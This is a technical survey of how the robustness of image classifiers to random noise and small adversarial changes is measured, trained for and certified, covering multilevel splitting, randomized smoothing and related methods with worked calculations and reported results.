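$$\Pr_{x,x' \sim D}\big(\|f(x')-f(x)\| \le k\,\|x'-x\| \;\big|\; \|x'-x\| \le \delta\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

For all but at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the pairs closer than $\delta$, the scores must differ by no more than $k$ times the distance between the inputs. Mangal and colleagues proposed an algorithm to check this but had not yet tested it. Of the 15 papers on estimation that Zhao lists, only theirs uses this definition. Most of the others measure robustness around one input at a time.

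Failure probabilities also fit existing engineering practice. Jet engines occasionally fail, and *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) describes how manufacturers calculate the mean time between failures and use it in a safety analysis of the whole jet engine system. A neural network's failure probability could be used in the same way, but the mere existence of a failing input could not. For most applications, the risk has to stay below a threshold, which need not be zero. Zhao cautions that safety depends on the whole system, including its backups and human supervisors, and that researchers have not settled how to use a model's failure probability to support a claim about the system.

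Webb and colleagues concede that against an effective attacker, the distance to the nearest failing input may matter more than how common such inputs are.

### How many noisy copies a plain count needs

Let $p$ be the failure probability. A tester who draws $n$ noisy copies and counts the failures gets an estimate with a typical relative error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}} .$$

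To bring the error down to 10%, the tester needs $n = 100/p$ copies, enough to see about 100 failures. For $p = 10^{-12}$, that means $10^{14}$ copies. Five million copies took about an hour on the largest network that Webb and colleagues tried, which has about two million parameters. At that speed, $10^{14}$ copies would take about 2,300 years. Even showing with 95% confidence that $p$ is below $10^{-12}$ would require $3 \times 10^{12}$ copies without a failure, which would take almost 70 years.

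A standard shortcut is importance sampling, which Mangal and colleagues planned to use. The tester draws from a different distribution in which failures are common, then weights each sample to correct for the change. But a suitable distribution is hard to find when an image has thousands of pixels, and with a poor one, a few samples with enormous weights can ruin the estimate.

### Splitting one rare event into a dozen common ones

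Webb and colleagues instead adapted multilevel splitting, a method that dates back to calculations of particle transmission in 1951. It needs a score that shows how close each noisy image comes to failing. Let $z_i(x)$ be the network's raw score for class $i$ and $c$ the correct class. The margin of failure is

$$s(x) = \max_{i \ne c}\,\big(z_i(x) - z_c(x)\big).$$

A negative value means that the correct class is ahead, and the model fails when $s(x) \ge 0$. Splitting approaches zero through a series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$. To reach the last level an image must also reach all the earlier ones, so with $L_0 = -\infty$,

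$$P\big(s(X) \ge 0\big) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(s(X) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(X) \ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

Each factor on the right can be as large as a tenth, which is easy to estimate. In the main experiment the procedure ran as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph from the perturbation distribution and compute the margin of each.
2. Set the first level so that the tenth of the copies closest to failing lie at or above it. Discard the other 9,000.
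3. Duplicate the survivors at random until there are 10,000 copies again.
4. Move every copy through 1,000 small random steps. With uniform noise, a copy takes a proposed step only if it stays within the allowed noise and at or above the current level. Otherwise it stays where it is. The duplicates gradually spread out over all the noisy images that reach the level.
5. Set a new level from the tenth of these copies closest to failing, and repeat until at least a tenth of the copies actually fail.

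The estimate is 0.1 raised to the number of completed rounds, times the share of copies that fail at the end. If five rounds pass and 37% of the copies then fail, the estimate is $0.1^5 \times 0.37 = 3.7 \times 10^{-6}$.

The fourth stage uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of methods that sample from a complicated distribution by taking random steps through it. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size as they go, aiming for an acceptance rate of about 23%. Larger steps explore faster but more often end below the level.

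For $p = 10^{-12}$ the procedure needs about twelve rounds, or 120 million runs of the network. If the moves produced independent copies, each factor would have a relative error of about 3%, and the twelve errors would combine to about 10%. Plain sampling needs $10^{14}$ runs for the same accuracy, almost a million times as many.

This is consistent with Butler and Finelli, who showed that testing flight software for such low failure rates would take impractically long. They assumed that a test shows only whether the program passed or failed. A classifier's margin also measures how close it came to failing, and the tester can use this to choose the next inputs. Ordinary software often has no such score, because a program can be correct on one input and badly wrong on the next.

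Some photographs may have no failing copies within the allowed noise. The levels would then keep rising without ever reaching zero. Webb and colleagues therefore choose a minimum probability in advance, stop once the running product falls below it, and report zero. A positive estimate comes with actual failing images, which prove that failures exist, but an estimate of zero is only statistical evidence that failures are rarer than the chosen minimum.

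### What the estimates looked like

To check the method against known answers, Webb and colleagues used a tiny network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found a violation for all 172 and none for the rest. Plain sampling with ten billion samples missed eight of the 172, and a run took about three minutes, compared with about three seconds for splitting. Where plain sampling produced enough failures for a reliable estimate, the two methods gave very similar estimates.

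The next experiments tested image classifiers on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). On both, the estimated failure probability fell smoothly as the noise weakened. The digit results were acceptable with 250 moves per round and highly accurate with 1,000. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values, needed more moves. Each splitting estimate took a few minutes, while a plain estimate with five billion samples took about twenty minutes.

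The largest test used the two-million-parameter network and CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. Splitting took between five and fifteen minutes and again agreed with plain sampling. But the plain runs used only five million samples, enough to estimate probabilities down to about $p = 2 \times 10^{-5}$ with 10% relative error, so plain sampling could not confirm the much smaller probabilities that splitting estimated for this network.

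Another experiment shows that a failure probability can be more informative than a yes-or-no answer. Webb and colleagues tracked a digit classifier during training meant to protect it against any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier was already mostly robust to random noise of that strength before this training began. The training reduced the failure probability at a strength of 0.2. At 0.3 it helped at first, but the classifier began to get worse again after about 20 passes through the training data, which a developer who tested only at 0.1 would have missed.

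### Failures that the score does not lead to

Splitting follows the margin towards zero, so it can miss a failure region whose surroundings look safe. Suppose that most failures near a photograph lie in a small pocket with probability $10^{-7}$, and that noisy images just outside the pocket have large margins. The other failures lie at the end of a gradual slope and have total probability $10^{-9}$. The first 10,000 copies would include one in the pocket in only about one run in a thousand. After the first round, the copies cannot cross the large-margin region around the pocket, because every step into it falls below the level, and they are very unlikely to jump straight into the pocket. Nearly every run would follow the slope instead and give an estimate of about $10^{-9}$, which is a hundred times too low.

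Repeating the estimate would not reveal this error, because the runs would agree. Webb and colleagues report error bars from 30 runs that are barely visible on their graphs. This is good evidence that chance has little effect on the result, but all 30 runs could still have missed the same pocket.

In theory, keeping the closest half or quarter of the copies in each round makes the estimates less variable, but in practice it biased them, especially for the rarest failures. Keeping a tenth worked better, and the number of moves then mattered little on the collision network. For a large image classifier, a sensible check is to increase the number of moves until the estimate stops changing.

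### The "last particle" method

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) adapts splitting to the more practical question of whether the failure probability is below a limit $p_c$ that the user sets. The method keeps a small number $N$ of noisy copies, often just two. At each step it replaces the copy furthest from failing with a new one that is closer to failing than the copy it replaces. If each replacement is an independent draw, the number of replacements before all the copies fail follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N \ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the model's failure probability.

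Because this distribution is known, the tester can decide beforehand how many steps to run. With two copies and $p = 10^{-10}$, the mean is 46 steps. If the procedure completes 64 steps without reaching failure, the tester certifies that $p$ is below $10^{-10}$. A model with a higher failure probability would pass this test at most 1% of the time, so the confidence level is 99%. Each replacement takes about 50 runs of the network, so the whole test takes about 3,200. Plain sampling would need $4.6 \times 10^{10}$ runs without a failure to support the same claim. Lowering the limit to $10^{-30}$ raises the number of steps only to 167.

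Tit and colleagues tested ResNet50, a standard network, on 100 images that it classified correctly from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They set the limit on failure probability at $10^{-15}$. With uniform noise of up to 2% of the pixel range, 81 images passed, each after about 1,500 runs of the network and 34 seconds. With noise of up to 6%, 59 passed. So a widely used classifier can get a photograph right and still fail to meet a strict limit under fairly weak random noise.

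The 99% figure assumes that the replacements are independent, which becomes true only as the number of random moves grows. With two copies, each replacement starts as a duplicate of the other copy, and 20 to 50 moves may not take it far from there. Tit and colleagues compared their method with an exact verifier on 225 cases from ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Their method certified nine cases that the exact verifier had rejected, which gives some reason for concern.

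They explain that their limit, $10^{-50}$, was not low enough, and note that ten repeated runs gave the same decisions. But the ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so a cube-shaped failure region with a probability of $10^{-50}$ would cover one ten-billionth of each input's range. Some failures may be confined to such tiny or infinitely thin regions, but it seems at least as likely that the random moves never reached an isolated region, which would also give the same decisions every time.

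The same three researchers later published *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023). Its method finds failures with fewer runs by using the network's gradients, which show how the score changes with each pixel, instead of treating the network as a black box.

### Bounds that need no sampling

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, calculate a bound from the network's weights instead of drawing samples. They start from existing methods for worst-case certificates, which find a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the allowed range of noise. Here the margin is the lead of the correct class over one wrong class, so a positive value is safe. For noise $\delta_i$ on pixel $i$, the lower bound has the form

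$$g(x+\delta) \;\ge\; m + \sum_i a_i\,\delta_i ,$$

where $m$ and the weights $a_i$ come from the network. If every $\delta_i$ can be as large as $\varepsilon$, a worst-case certificate requires $m > \varepsilon \sum_i |a_i|$, which allows for every pixel changing in the most harmful direction at once. Random noise almost never does this. If the $\delta_i$ are independent and average zero, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of random terms strays from its mean, gives

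$$P(\text{the wrong class wins}) \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\,\varepsilon^2\sum_i a_i^2}\right).$$

For an image with 784 pixels and equal weights $a$, the worst-case certificate requires $m$ to exceed $784\,\varepsilon a$, but an $m$ of about $120\,\varepsilon a$ is enough to keep the failure probability at or below $10^{-4}$. If the linear function stayed the same, the probability bound would therefore allow noise six and a half times as strong as the certificate does.

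Weng and colleagues report much smaller gains. At a probability of 99.99%, the certified noise strength rose by up to 78.9% for small networks and 32.8% for large ones. One reason is that the linear function has to hold over the whole range of noise, so it becomes looser as the range widens. The 99.99% is the probability that the noise leaves the correct class ahead. Weng and colleagues call it a confidence level, but it isn't a statistical one because their method involves no sampling.

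This approach cannot miss an isolated pocket of failures, which is its great advantage over splitting. But it needs full access to the network and a noise distribution simple enough for the formula. The bound may also be far above the true failure probability, so a developer who gets a poor result can't tell whether the network is fragile or the bound is loose.

### Guessing the tail from the bulk

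For each noisy copy of a photograph, Levy and Katz record the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class. They assume a shape for the distribution of these scores, so they need only a few hundred to a few thousand samples per photograph. A copy counts as a failure only if its score exceeds a threshold such as 60%, because they expect a safety-critical system to warn its operator when confidence is low. This definition makes failures rarer than ordinary misclassifications, and it relies on a warning that their method does not provide.

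In the worked example, 10,000 noisy copies of one image had an average wrong-class confidence of 49.9%, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. The scores appeared to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The 60% threshold is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and under that distribution 95.91% of copies fall below it.

Fewer than 13% of the images in the CIFAR-10 test set produced normally distributed scores. For the others, Levy and Katz apply the Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make their distribution more normal. If the transformed scores still fail the normality test, the method returns no estimate.

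Levy and Katz argue that this check makes the estimates sound, but it can only test the part of the curve where there are data. Among 10,000 normal samples, the most extreme usually lies a little under four standard deviations from the average. A failure probability of $10^{-9}$, the aviation target they cite as a motive, corresponds to six standard deviations. The sample provides no evidence that the curve keeps its shape between those two points. The method is reasonable for comparing images or classes quickly, and it showed that a model's robustness varies considerably from class to class. It provides only weak evidence for a very low failure probability, because the figure comes mostly from the assumed shape of the curve.

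### Training on the worst few per cent of the noise

Developers concerned with random failures can also train against them directly, most simply by adding random noise to the training images. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, argue for training and testing with random corruptions, partly because robustness to attacks often carries over poorly from the training images to new ones. Zhao reports that adding noise significantly improved probabilistic robustness, and that the improvement carried over to new images.

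Averaging over all the noise has a drawback: thousands of harmless copies can drown out the few that cause errors. Adversarial training has the opposite problem, since it cares only about the most damaging copy, however improbable. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose something in between. They minimise the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of the random perturbations, a quantity that investors use to measure large losses and call conditional value at risk:

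$$\mathrm{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\; \Big\{ \alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\, \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[\max(0,\ \ell(x+\delta) - \alpha)\big] \Big\} .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and the best $\alpha$ is the threshold that separates the worst share of the noise from the rest. For each image, the training program draws random perturbations, adjusts $\alpha$, and then updates the network using only the perturbations whose loss exceeds $\alpha$. This is ordinary training with noise when $\rho = 1$ and approaches adversarial training as $\rho$ shrinks.

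Robey and colleagues also prove that ignoring a small share of perturbations can greatly reduce the accuracy lost by making a classifier robust. In a simple problem with two bell-shaped clouds of data in $d$ dimensions, protecting against every small change lowers accuracy however large $d$ is. If the classifier may ignore a fixed share of the changes, the loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$, because in many dimensions a random change is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the one direction that separates the classes.

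On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 8/255 (about 3% of the pixel range), they obtained these results:

| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Correct on at least 99% of noisy copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84.4% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Worst share of the noise | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that raises the loss most. The new method kept almost all of the ordinary accuracy and did best under random noise, but an attacker could defeat it on more than 99% of images. The new method's advantage was smaller on house numbers from street photographs, where it was correct on 95.0% of unaltered images and passed the 99% criterion on 91.7%. The best adversarial method there reached 93.9% and 89.2% on the same measures, but it withstood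 attacks on 52% of images, compared with 3% for the new method.

In their benchmark study, Zhang and colleagues propose what they call a bold hypothesis, "PR is free", meaning that strong adversarial training already gives good probabilistic robustness, so special methods may add little. The CIFAR-10 table seems to contradict this, but the comparison depends on whether you count images that a model already gets wrong without noise. Of the images each model got right without noise, about 98% also met the 99% criterion for the adversarially trained model, compared with 94% for the model trained on the worst share of the noise and 84% for the ordinary one. The adversarially trained model is therefore the most stable, but it still makes more errors under noise because it gets ten more images in every hundred wrong even without noise.

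### Probabilistic adversarial training

Two recent methods try to improve robustness to noise while keeping some protection against attacks. One of them, AT-PR, searches for the widest region of failing inputs near each training image, whereas adversarial training searches for the single most damaging input. Zhang and colleagues found that AT-PR balanced the different goals better but needed a lot of computation.

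The other, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026), generates training examples by a random walk. One force pulls the image back towards the original, and another pushes it towards a higher loss. This yields a variety of damaging images instead of one worst case. The method then weights each example in a batch in proportion to $e^{-\beta \ell}$, so the most extreme ones count for less.

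They justify the method with a lower bound on probabilistic robustness, expressed through the distance between two probability distributions. Written out, the bound is simple:

$$P(\text{failure}) \;\le\; \frac{\text{average loss under random noise}}{\text{smallest loss that a failing image can have}} .$$

With the usual loss function, a failing image has a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, because the correct class gets at most half the probability. If the average loss is 0.07, the failure probability is therefore at most about 10%. This bound directly supports lowering the average loss under plain random noise, which developers can do by adding noise to the training images, but it does not explain why the more elaborate search should work better.

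For CIFAR-10 and a network called ResNet-18, the results were:

| Training method | Correct on unaltered images | Correct under attack | Robustness to noise, scale 0.1 | Robustness to noise, scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% |
| Probabilistic adversarial | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% |

The new method scored highest under noise for both networks and both datasets in the study, and its lead grew as the noise got stronger. However, its accuracy was about 13 percentage points lower under attack than with PGD training, and about 11 points lower on unaltered images than with ordinary training. The method takes 100 steps to generate each example, while the competing methods took ten. A full training run of 100 passes, at seven minutes each, takes almost twelve hours on one graphics processor.

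The robustness scores in the last two columns cannot be the share of all noisy images that the model classifies correctly, because a model that gets 82% of unaltered images right is very unlikely to get 95% of noisy ones right. If the scores cover only images that the model classified correctly without noise, then under the stronger noise the model trained with the new method classifies about 66% of all images correctly, and the PGD-trained model about 63%.

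It is also unclear how much the weights contribute. In theory, $\beta$ should be much larger, but then the difficult examples would have almost no influence on training, so Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir use 0.001. At that value, two examples whose losses differ by 10 get weights that differ by only 1%. Yet removing the weights lowered the larger network's score on CIFAR-100 from 67.1% to 64.0% under the strongest noise. It made no difference for the smaller network. The tables give one figure per setting, without the spread over repeated training runs, so chance may account for part of the gap.

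To measure robustness, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir drew 100 noisy copies of each image. By the 3/n rule, if the model makes no errors on those copies, we can conclude only that its failure probability for that image is below about 3%. The strictest criterion that Robey and colleagues used still allows a model to fail on one copy in a hundred. Both studies therefore show that training can reduce fairly common failures. Splitting estimates on the same models before and after training would be needed to find out whether it also removes the one-in-a-billion failures that splitting can detect.

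## Certified image classifiers: guarantees against every small change

A model that fails on one in a trillion noisy copies of a photograph is reliable under that noise, but an attacker can search for the failing copy. Protection against every such search requires a certificate, which is a bound on the model's behaviour, proved under stated assumptions. For an image classifier, the certificate is usually a radius around a photograph within which no change alters the label.

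The radius here is a Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could raise a single value from zero to full brightness, or move a thousand values by about 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

### A vote among noisy copies

In 2019, exact verification could not handle networks large enough to classify ImageNet photographs, but randomised smoothing could, because it needs only the network's outputs. Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed the method with a looser guarantee. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the largest radius of change within which the method can guarantee that the prediction stays the same.

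The method turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a smoothed classifier $g$, which returns the label that $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the photograph:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Every pixel value receives independent noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$.

Suppose $f$ labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who changes the photograph by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. If $\delta$ is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of "cat" votes can't fall far. Cohen and colleagues prove that it falls furthest when the boundary between the labels is flat and at right angles to $\delta$. The share is then $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|/\sigma\big)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the part of a standard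 bell curve that lies below $z$. "Cat" keeps its majority while this share exceeds one half, which is true for every change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p}) .$$

Here $\underline{p}$ is a lower bound on $p$, because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network. If $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\underline{p} = 0.99$, then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16, so no change shorter than 1.16 can alter the majority label. The vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

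To obtain the lower bound, Cohen and colleagues first classify 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label. They then classify 100,000 fresh copies, count how many receive that label, and use the count to compute the bound with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains.

### How the number of samples limits the radius

Even if every noisy copy gets the same label, the tester can't conclude that $p$ is exactly 1. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, $n$ unanimous votes support a lower bound of $\alpha^{1/n}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. The largest radius that anyone can certify is therefore

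$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.001$, this gives:

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.17 |

Stronger noise raises the limit in proportion but makes the photographs harder to recognise. Taking more samples takes longer, and Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. They considered the splitting method of Webb and colleagues, which needs far fewer runs for rare failures, but rejected it because it seemed to lack a formal guarantee that holds with high probability.

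The number of runs matters more for larger models. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls tens to hundreds of thousands of runs per input impractical for large models that handle both images and text. Using fewer runs makes the certificates more conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) used 200 runs per input, and the share of cases in which its classifier withstood attacks was up to 30 percentage points higher than the share its certificates covered. Some of that gap may be due to weak attacks, since the attackers prepared them on a different model.

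### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

In the example with a radius of 1.16, $f$ may mislabel up to 1% of the noisy copies. The developer adds the noise on purpose to build the classifier, and the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones in the vote, so this 1% is not a failure probability for the user.

The second probability is $\alpha$, the chance that an unusually favourable random sample leads the procedure to report too large a radius. If $\alpha$ is 0.1% per photograph, certifying a million photographs will produce up to a thousand overstated radii on average. An overstated radius results in a misclassification only if somebody finds a change within it that alters the label.

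The certificate does not give the failure rate in use. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything gets a unanimous vote, and therefore the largest possible radius, on every photograph, even those that don't show a dog. Changes in use may also be larger than the radius, and the photographs may differ from those the tester certified.

Researchers address the first of these problems by reporting certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the ImageNet classifier of Cohen and colleagues labeled 67% of unaltered photographs correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. If the test photographs matched the operational profile, the classifier's failure probability would be about 33% without an attacker and at most about 51% against any attacker who stays within that radius. The certified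 figure comes from 500 photographs, so it has an uncertainty of about four percentage points.

A user who can't wait 110 seconds can take a vote among 100 copies in 0.15 seconds. With so few votes, the result is often too close to call, and the classifier abstained on 12% of photographs, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies. An attacker can exploit this by using a change slightly smaller than the certified radius to bring the vote close to a tie. The classifier then gives no answer rather than a wrong label, which is still a failure in a system that has to respond.

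### Certified accuracy since 2019

In 2019, certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Most of the later progress came from better ways of handling noise. An ordinary classifier is inaccurate on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on such images. Carlini and colleagues instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, and passed the result to a standard classifier.

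*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this method at 64.4% for radius 0.5 and 52.4% for radius 1, with $\sigma = 0.5$. Carlini and colleagues had reported 71% at radius 0.5 with weaker noise, the highest figure here for that radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a new record on ImageNet after training the classifier to tolerate the diffusion model's mistakes. In May 2026, *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* reported that diffusion-based methods still scored higher than its own method on ImageNet, although its own ran about nine to twelve times faster.

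These figures are sensitive to details of the test. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports 51.6% at radius 0.5, where Sun and colleagues got 64.4% with what looks like the same diffusion model, classifier, noise and sample size. A difference of a few points between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

Sun and colleagues also tried choosing the noise separately for each photograph. A second smoothed classifier picks the noise level, and the certificate holds only as far as that choice stays the same. At radius 1, this method reached 48.0%, compared with 41.0% for an earlier adaptive method. But the fixed noise of 0.5 did better at every radius up to 1.5. However, it certifies nothing at radius 2, because with 10,000 samples it can't certify a radius above 1.6.

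Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid sampling in *LipNeXt* by building a network from layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. If the correct class has a large enough lead, a small change to the image can't overturn it, so one run of the network gives a certificate with no chance of sampling error. They scaled the design to between one and two billion parameters. Zargarbashi and colleagues report that its best certified accuracy on ImageNet is 41.2% at radius 0.14, well below the 56.1% they got at that radius from a much smaller smoothed network with 2,000 runs per photograph.

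### Why rare noise failures and nearby errors go together

The formula for the certified radius also explains why a model can be very reliable under noise and still have adversarial examples close by. Suppose that the boundary near a photograph is flat and that noise causes an error with probability $\mu$. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that the nearest error is then at distance

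$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

An error rate of 1% at $\sigma = 0.1$ puts the nearest error about 0.23 away. For an image with $N$ values, the typical length of the noise is $\sigma\sqrt{N}$. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length is about 39, roughly 170 times the distance to the nearest error.

Random noise rarely causes an error despite its length, because it spreads over 150,528 directions and only one of them leads straight to the boundary. Along that direction, the noise typically moves the image by about 0.1, and it moves the image at least 0.23 toward the boundary in only one draw in a hundred. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction. A change of length 0.23 spread evenly over the photograph would alter each value by about a seventh of one brightness step, which nobody could see.

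The boundary moves away only slowly as failures under random noise become rarer. If the failure probability falls from 1% to one in a trillion, the distance in the formula grows from 0.23 to 0.70. A classifier could therefore do extremely well in random-noise tests and still have an adversarial example with a change too small for a person to see.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the prediction on several image classifiers. For each photograph, they found the noise level that made the classifier wrong 1% of the time, then used an attack program to look for the nearest error. For most photographs, the distance to that error was close to the prediction. For adversarially trained models, errors were somewhat further away than predicted. For one photograph of a panda, they were closer. The formula predicted an error labelled "miniature poodle" at a distance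 of 0.246, an attack found one at 0.189, and a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024.

A theorem about Gaussian noise shows that if the error rate under noise is $\mu$, at least half of the noisy images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region's boundary. The theorem guarantees adversarial examples close to these noisy images but not to the original photograph, for which Ford and colleagues rely on their experiments.

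When the boundary is flat, smoothing does not change the classifier, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the boundary. Smoothing helps when small pockets of errors lie near the photograph. An attacker can exploit a pocket in the original classifier even if only one noisy copy in ten million falls inside it, and splitting may never find it, but the pocket has almost no effect on a majority vote.

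### An attacker does not draw at random

The security objection to failure probabilities is that an attacker who can use the network's gradients may find a one-in-a-trillion failure in seconds. The attacker can then submit the same image repeatedly, and a deterministic classifier will fail every time.

Ian Goodfellow makes a version of this argument in a dissenting passage of a paper he co-wrote, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). He argues that the volume of errors is usually irrelevant to security, and that it matters more whether errors are easy to find, work on many models and can be repeated. One simple attack produces changes that have zero probability under any smooth noise distribution, yet it fools most undefended models.

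In terms of the operational profile, an attacker changes the distribution of inputs. Let $q$ be the share of requests that come from attackers, $a$ the chance that an attacker's input causes a failure, and $\lambda$ the failure probability on all other requests. The overall failure probability is

$$(1-q)\,\lambda + q\,a .$$

If $\lambda$ is $10^{-9}$ and one request in a million comes from an attacker with an input that always works, the total failure probability is about $10^{-6}$, a thousand times the estimate from testing on ordinary inputs. Failure probabilities are still meaningful under attack, but the total now depends mostly on $q$, the fraction of requests that come from such attackers, and no test of the model can measure $q$.

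The formula also helps with choosing a defence. In the CIFAR-10 results of Robey and colleagues, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten percentage points and raised accuracy under attack by about 46 points. On these figures, it reduces total errors only if attackers send more than about 18% of the images. Gilmer and colleagues show a similar calculation for another defence, with a threshold of 7.1%. Both thresholds would be much lower if a failure under attack did more harm than an ordinary one, as it often would.

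Gilmer and colleagues mainly argue that researchers should base their model of the attacker on the application. Most papers on defences give the attacker a random photograph and allow only a tiny change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers must obey this limit and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Spammers compose their images from scratch, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing can crop the picture as much as their viewers will tolerate.

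An attacker who can choose the photograph might not need to change it. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Against the smoothed classifier with 67% accuracy, this would take three attempts on average. Defences that lower ordinary accuracy therefore make this attack easier. Gilmer and colleagues also drew random lines across handwritten digits to test a model that had resisted many attempts to break it with small changes. They typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

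Their argument weakens the case for small-radius certificates as a security measure, but it doesn't support using failure probabilities under noise instead. Real attackers usually have more freedom than the norm ball allows, and random noise describes them even less well. A very low failure probability on ordinary inputs doesn't stop them either. In an artificial high-dimensional problem, Gilmer and several other researchers had found that an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that failed on fewer than one in $10^8$ test inputs.

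A failure probability is the right measure for sensor noise and other disturbances that nobody controls, provided the test uses the right distribution. A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including attacks nobody has invented yet, which is valuable if something in the application keeps attackers within that radius. If nothing does, a developer can't tell from either number whether the system is secure, and has to look at what attackers can do.

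### Cheaper certificates that are sometimes wrong

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose a compromise between the cost of smoothing and the strength of its guarantee. Their proxy certificate replaces thousands of votes with a single check: add noise to the photograph once, run the network and approve the label if the network's confidence in it exceeds a threshold. The approval can be wrong, but the threshold limits how often this happens on average. If $x$ is the original photograph and $\tilde{x}$ the version that the attacker submits, the guarantee is

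$$P\big(\text{the label of } \tilde{x} \text{ differs from that of } x, \text{ and the proxy approves } \tilde{x}\big) \le \tau ,$$

with the tolerance $\tau$ usually set at 5%. The guarantee is marginal: it is an average over future photographs, over the noise and over the images that the developer used to set the threshold. An ordinary smoothing certificate applies to each photograph separately.

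To set the threshold, the developer collects between 200 and 500 unlabelled images from the expected population and runs the expensive certificate on each. Only the images that it refuses can lead to a wrong approval. Let $k$ be the number of refused images that the cheap check would approve, out of $n$ images in all. The developer chooses the most lenient threshold for which

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \;\le\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

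The right-hand side is the tolerance $\tau$, reduced to allow for an attacker who can change the photograph by up to $r$. With $\tau = 5\%$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, it is 2.7% at $r = 0.14$ and 0.08% at $r = 0.75$. Meeting the 0.08% limit would take about 1,200 images even if $k$ were zero, which probably explains why the standard version of the method has no results at $r = 0.75$.

On ImageNet with a ResNet-50 network, the results at radius 0.14 were:

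| Method | Photographs approved | Runs per photograph, including the label |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy, then smoothing if it refuses | 72.4% | 829 |

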